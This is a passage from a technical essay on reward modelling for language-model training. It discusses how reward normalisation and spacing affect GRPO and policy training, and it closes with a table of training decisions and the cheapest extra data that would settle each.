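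The opposite happened in *GDPO* (2026), where a small model learning to call software tools received separate rewards for correctness and format. Training without the division lowered the share of outputs with the right format from 76% to zero, but it lowered average accuracy by only about one percentage point. In a simpler setting with a bonus for diverse answers, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculated that the division would move the point at which training settles from 0.875 to 0.686. A trained nine-billion-parameter model reached 0.695.

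Other experiments changed the scale or the normalising formula. *RRC* (2026) varied a reward scaling factor from 0.05 to 10 and found stable performance up to 0.5 but a gradual decline above 1. It attributes both findings to GRPO's normalisation. But dividing by the standard deviation would cancel any factor that multiplied the whole reward, so the decline probably has another cause. In *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), which trained a model to write programs for optimisation problems, changing the normalising formula cut the pass rate from 97.8% to 70.4%. That result varied widely over three runs, and the rewards came from the task, not from human preferences.

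The spacing of rewards can affect policy training even when their order is right. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated a reward model's scores as the true rewards, then compressed the gaps between them without changing their order. A reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for picking the best of $N$ responses, but training a policy on the compressed scores raised the true reward more slowly than training with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. They had first put all the rewards on a common scale, so differences in overall scale don't explain this result. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell. The spacing inferred from comparisons depends on the assumed link function, so that assumption can affect how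 quickly a policy improves.

A unit chosen by convention can therefore change the trained model considerably. These experiments can help a developer choose a unit that works well in training, but they don't show whether it gives each prompt the right weight.

### Choosing extra data for a decision

Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two data sources rules out reward functions that the other allows, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. The developer can therefore keep the existing comparisons and add a small amount of another kind of data, such as golden questions, which are comparisons with a known answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models each annotator's consistency, which is 0 for random labelling and 1 in the ideal case. If several annotators answer the same golden questions, the developer can use their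 error rates to compare their consistency.

The table lists common decisions and what is probably the cheapest data that would settle each one.

| Decision | Quantity needed | Do pairwise labels identify it? | Assumption that would suffice | Cheapest extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the response that wins more votes | Vote share | Yes | None, if the annotators are a random sample | None |
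| Pick the response with the higher mean reward | Sign of the mean gap | No | Reward gaps are symmetric around their mean | Response times, if annotators are equally cautious |
| Pick by mean minus deviation | Variance of each response | No | Independent normal rewards, with at least five responses per prompt | "Acceptable" and "excellent" labels |
| Ask a human when a response's deviation exceeds a fixed number | Deviation in a fixed unit | No | Independent normal rewards and a known noise scale | "Acceptable" and "excellent" labels |
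| Collect more labels on a pair | Uncertainty about the vote share | Yes, with enough labels on that pair | The model pools similar pairs correctly | A second annotator's label on a sample of pairs |
| Compare average rewards across prompts | A common unit, and a common zero if the prompts differ | No | Equal noise on every prompt, and the same prompts for both models | Stated payments for improvements |
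| Train a policy with a fixed penalty | Reward gap relative to the penalty | No, only relative to the noise | Equal, known noise on every prompt | Stated payments on a sample of prompts, plus a limit on drift |
| Average or personalise | Persistent disagreement | No, unless the vote is unanimous | Each person always gives the same answer | The same question to the same person twice |
| Offer a user two different drafts | Correlation between rewards | No | Independent rewards with equal noise | Choices among three responses |
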